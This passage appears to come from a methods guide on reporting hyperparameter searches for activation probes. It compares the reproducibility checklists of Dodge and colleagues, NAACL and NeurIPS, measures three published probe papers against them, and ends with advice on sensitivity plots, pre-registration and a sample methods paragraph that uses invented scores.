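In 2019, Dodge and colleagues wrote a checklist for experiments with a hyperparameter search. It covers the bounds of each hyperparameter, the search method, the number of trials, and the best configuration and the criterion for choosing it. It also includes the validation score corresponding to each test score, and either the expected-best-score curve or another measure of how scores vary with the number of trials.

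Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 24% gave validation accuracy, 10% the number of trials and 8% the search bounds. A reader of most of these papers could copy the winning settings but couldn't tell how long the search had been. For one question-answering model whose search budget was unreported, Dodge and colleagues estimated that random search needed about 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor, before its expected score matched the published one.

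Conferences have since adopted similar lists. NAACL, another language-processing conference, includes the exact number of training and evaluation runs in its *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021). NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, asks researchers how they chose their hyperparameters and whether they reported error bars. In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) complains of "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS rules and quotes a 2024 request that researchers state which factors of variability their error bars capture.

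That addition is useful for probes. McKenzie and colleagues base their main error bars on three training runs. They give none for language models that classify through a prompt, reasoning that those models are deterministic. But a different sample of conversations would change a deterministic model's score too, so an interval from resampling the test texts would have suited both the probes and the prompted models.

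The checklists mostly make omissions visible rather than forbid them. NeurIPS (2022) accepted "no" with a proper justification, such as error bars requiring too much computation, and NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. Limited compute is rarely a good excuse with probes, since resampling saved scores requires no training.

### Three published papers against the list

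| | Bajwa and Poesio | McKenzie and colleagues | Tyagi and Heimersheim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ranges | All 32 layers; probe settings fixed | "Reasonable" values | Full ranges for C, learning rate and decay |
| Settings tried per probe | One | Not stated | 8 for linear, 30 for attention |
| Values used | Yes | Yes | Defaults only, not the tuned values |
| Seeds | One for the splits; three attention probes, averaged | Three or five runs | Five or ten, shuffling the splits |
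| Data version | Fixed revisions and file hashes | Link to a repository | Link to a repository |
| Package versions | Yes | Not in the settings appendix | No |

Bajwa and Poesio's appendices are the most complete of the three. Someone with the same hardware should be able to reproduce their AUROCs and the exact membership of each fold. They took their penalty of λ = 10 from an earlier deception study by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and report no search over it, so we don't know how well the probes would do after tuning. The penalty's strength also depends on whether their code sums or averages the loss, as explained in the section on ranges.

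Two papers can also list the same settings but use different training schedules. Bajwa and Poesio list 200 epochs and a starting learning rate of 0.005 for the attention probe, as do McKenzie and colleagues. But Bajwa and Poesio update the weights once per epoch, which makes 200 updates, while McKenzie and colleagues update them after every 64 texts. With the 1,200 training texts in the running example, that would make about 3,800 updates, unless training stopped early. Too little training probably isn't the main cause of the gap on the shared conversations, because Bajwa and Poesio's probe scored 0.996 on held-out texts like its training data.

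McKenzie and colleagues list their final settings but describe the search only as "a grid of reasonable hyperparameter values". A reader can look for the grid in the code repository they link to, but should check whether that version of the code produced the published results, since the project changed over time. For instance, the team chose the prompts for its language-model baselines on an earlier version of the data, which it says is why some of the choices weren't the best.

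They also acknowledge that their search wasn't exhaustive and that more tuning could change the rankings. Tuning had a large effect on one of their baselines, a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B. Accumulating gradients over 4 batches gave an AUROC of about 0.9 on one development dataset, while 128 batches gave less than 0.7. Their probes beat this baseline overall, but it's hard to know how much of that lead comes from tuning without the number of settings tried for each method.

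Tyagi and Heimersheim report the search ranges that McKenzie and colleagues leave out, but not the values that cross-validation selected, so a reader can't reproduce the tuned probe or check whether the best C was at the edge of its range. It is also unclear which datasets with synthetic positives they used. The methods appendix lists datasets with two to five times the original number of positives, but the results also discuss ten and twenty times. A released run log would show which ones they trained on.

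Kramár and colleagues give their threshold rule as a formula with every weight, so anyone could apply it to new data. However, they describe their layer only as one "from the middle of the model". Outsiders couldn't extract that layer's activations anyway, because the model is proprietary, but the description also gives a team with another model little help in deciding where to start its search.

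### Sensitivity plots, extended ranges and plans

A sensitivity plot shows the validation score against one setting. Readers can use it to judge how carefully they need to tune that setting on their own data, which they can't do from the winning value alone. The plot should include every value tried, mark the chosen one, and show how large a difference could be due to noise. For the running example, the natural plot is AUROC against C at the selected layer, with one line for each aggregation.

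The plot also has to cover the settings that matter. Tyagi and Heimersheim plot AUROC against C for linear probes and against weight decay for attention probes. They also searched over the learning rate but don't plot it. According to the earlier arithmetic, weight decay has very little effect in runs this short, so a learning-rate plot would have been more useful.

If the researcher extends a range partway through the sweep, the write-up should give both the original and the final range. Suppose the best C in the running example is 10⁵, the highest value tried, and the researcher adds 10⁶ and 10⁷. This adds 192 fits, for a total of 1,248. Reporting only "13 values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁷" would hide that earlier results guided the search. Readers also need to know whether the baselines' ranges could be extended in the same way. Dodge and colleagues consider manual searches the least reproducible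 kind, because different people make different decisions after each result. A written rule for extending ranges removes most of that problem.

The rule belongs in a short plan, along with the main metric, the selection rule, the tie-breaker, the planned comparisons and the number of times the researcher will score the test set. Committing the plan to version control before any code reads the test labels records its date. The researcher can still depart from the plan later. For example, if recall turns out to matter more than AUROC, they can report AUROC as planned and describe recall as a later addition. A plan helps less when the team already knows the test set well from earlier projects, and new test texts are then the better protection.

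### A sample methods paragraph

The logistic-regression sweep could appear in a paper as follows, with the invented scores from the results table:

"We trained L2-penalised logistic regressions on residual-stream activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (bfloat16; Transformers hidden states 1 to 32), excluding template markers and standardising on the 1,200 training texts. We swept 32 layers, three aggregations (mean, last token and per-dimension maximum) and 11 values of scikit-learn's C from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, and all 1,056 fits converged. As planned before opening the test set, we chose the probe with the highest AUROC on 400 validation texts. It used the mean at layer 16 with C = 0.01, and scored 0.915 on the validation texts and 0.902 on 400 test texts (95% interval from resampling the test texts: 0.871 to 0.933). When we refitted it on 20 random 80% subsets of the training texts, its AUROC had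 a median of 0.899 and ranged from 0.893 to 0.905. We release the splits, run log and per-text scores."
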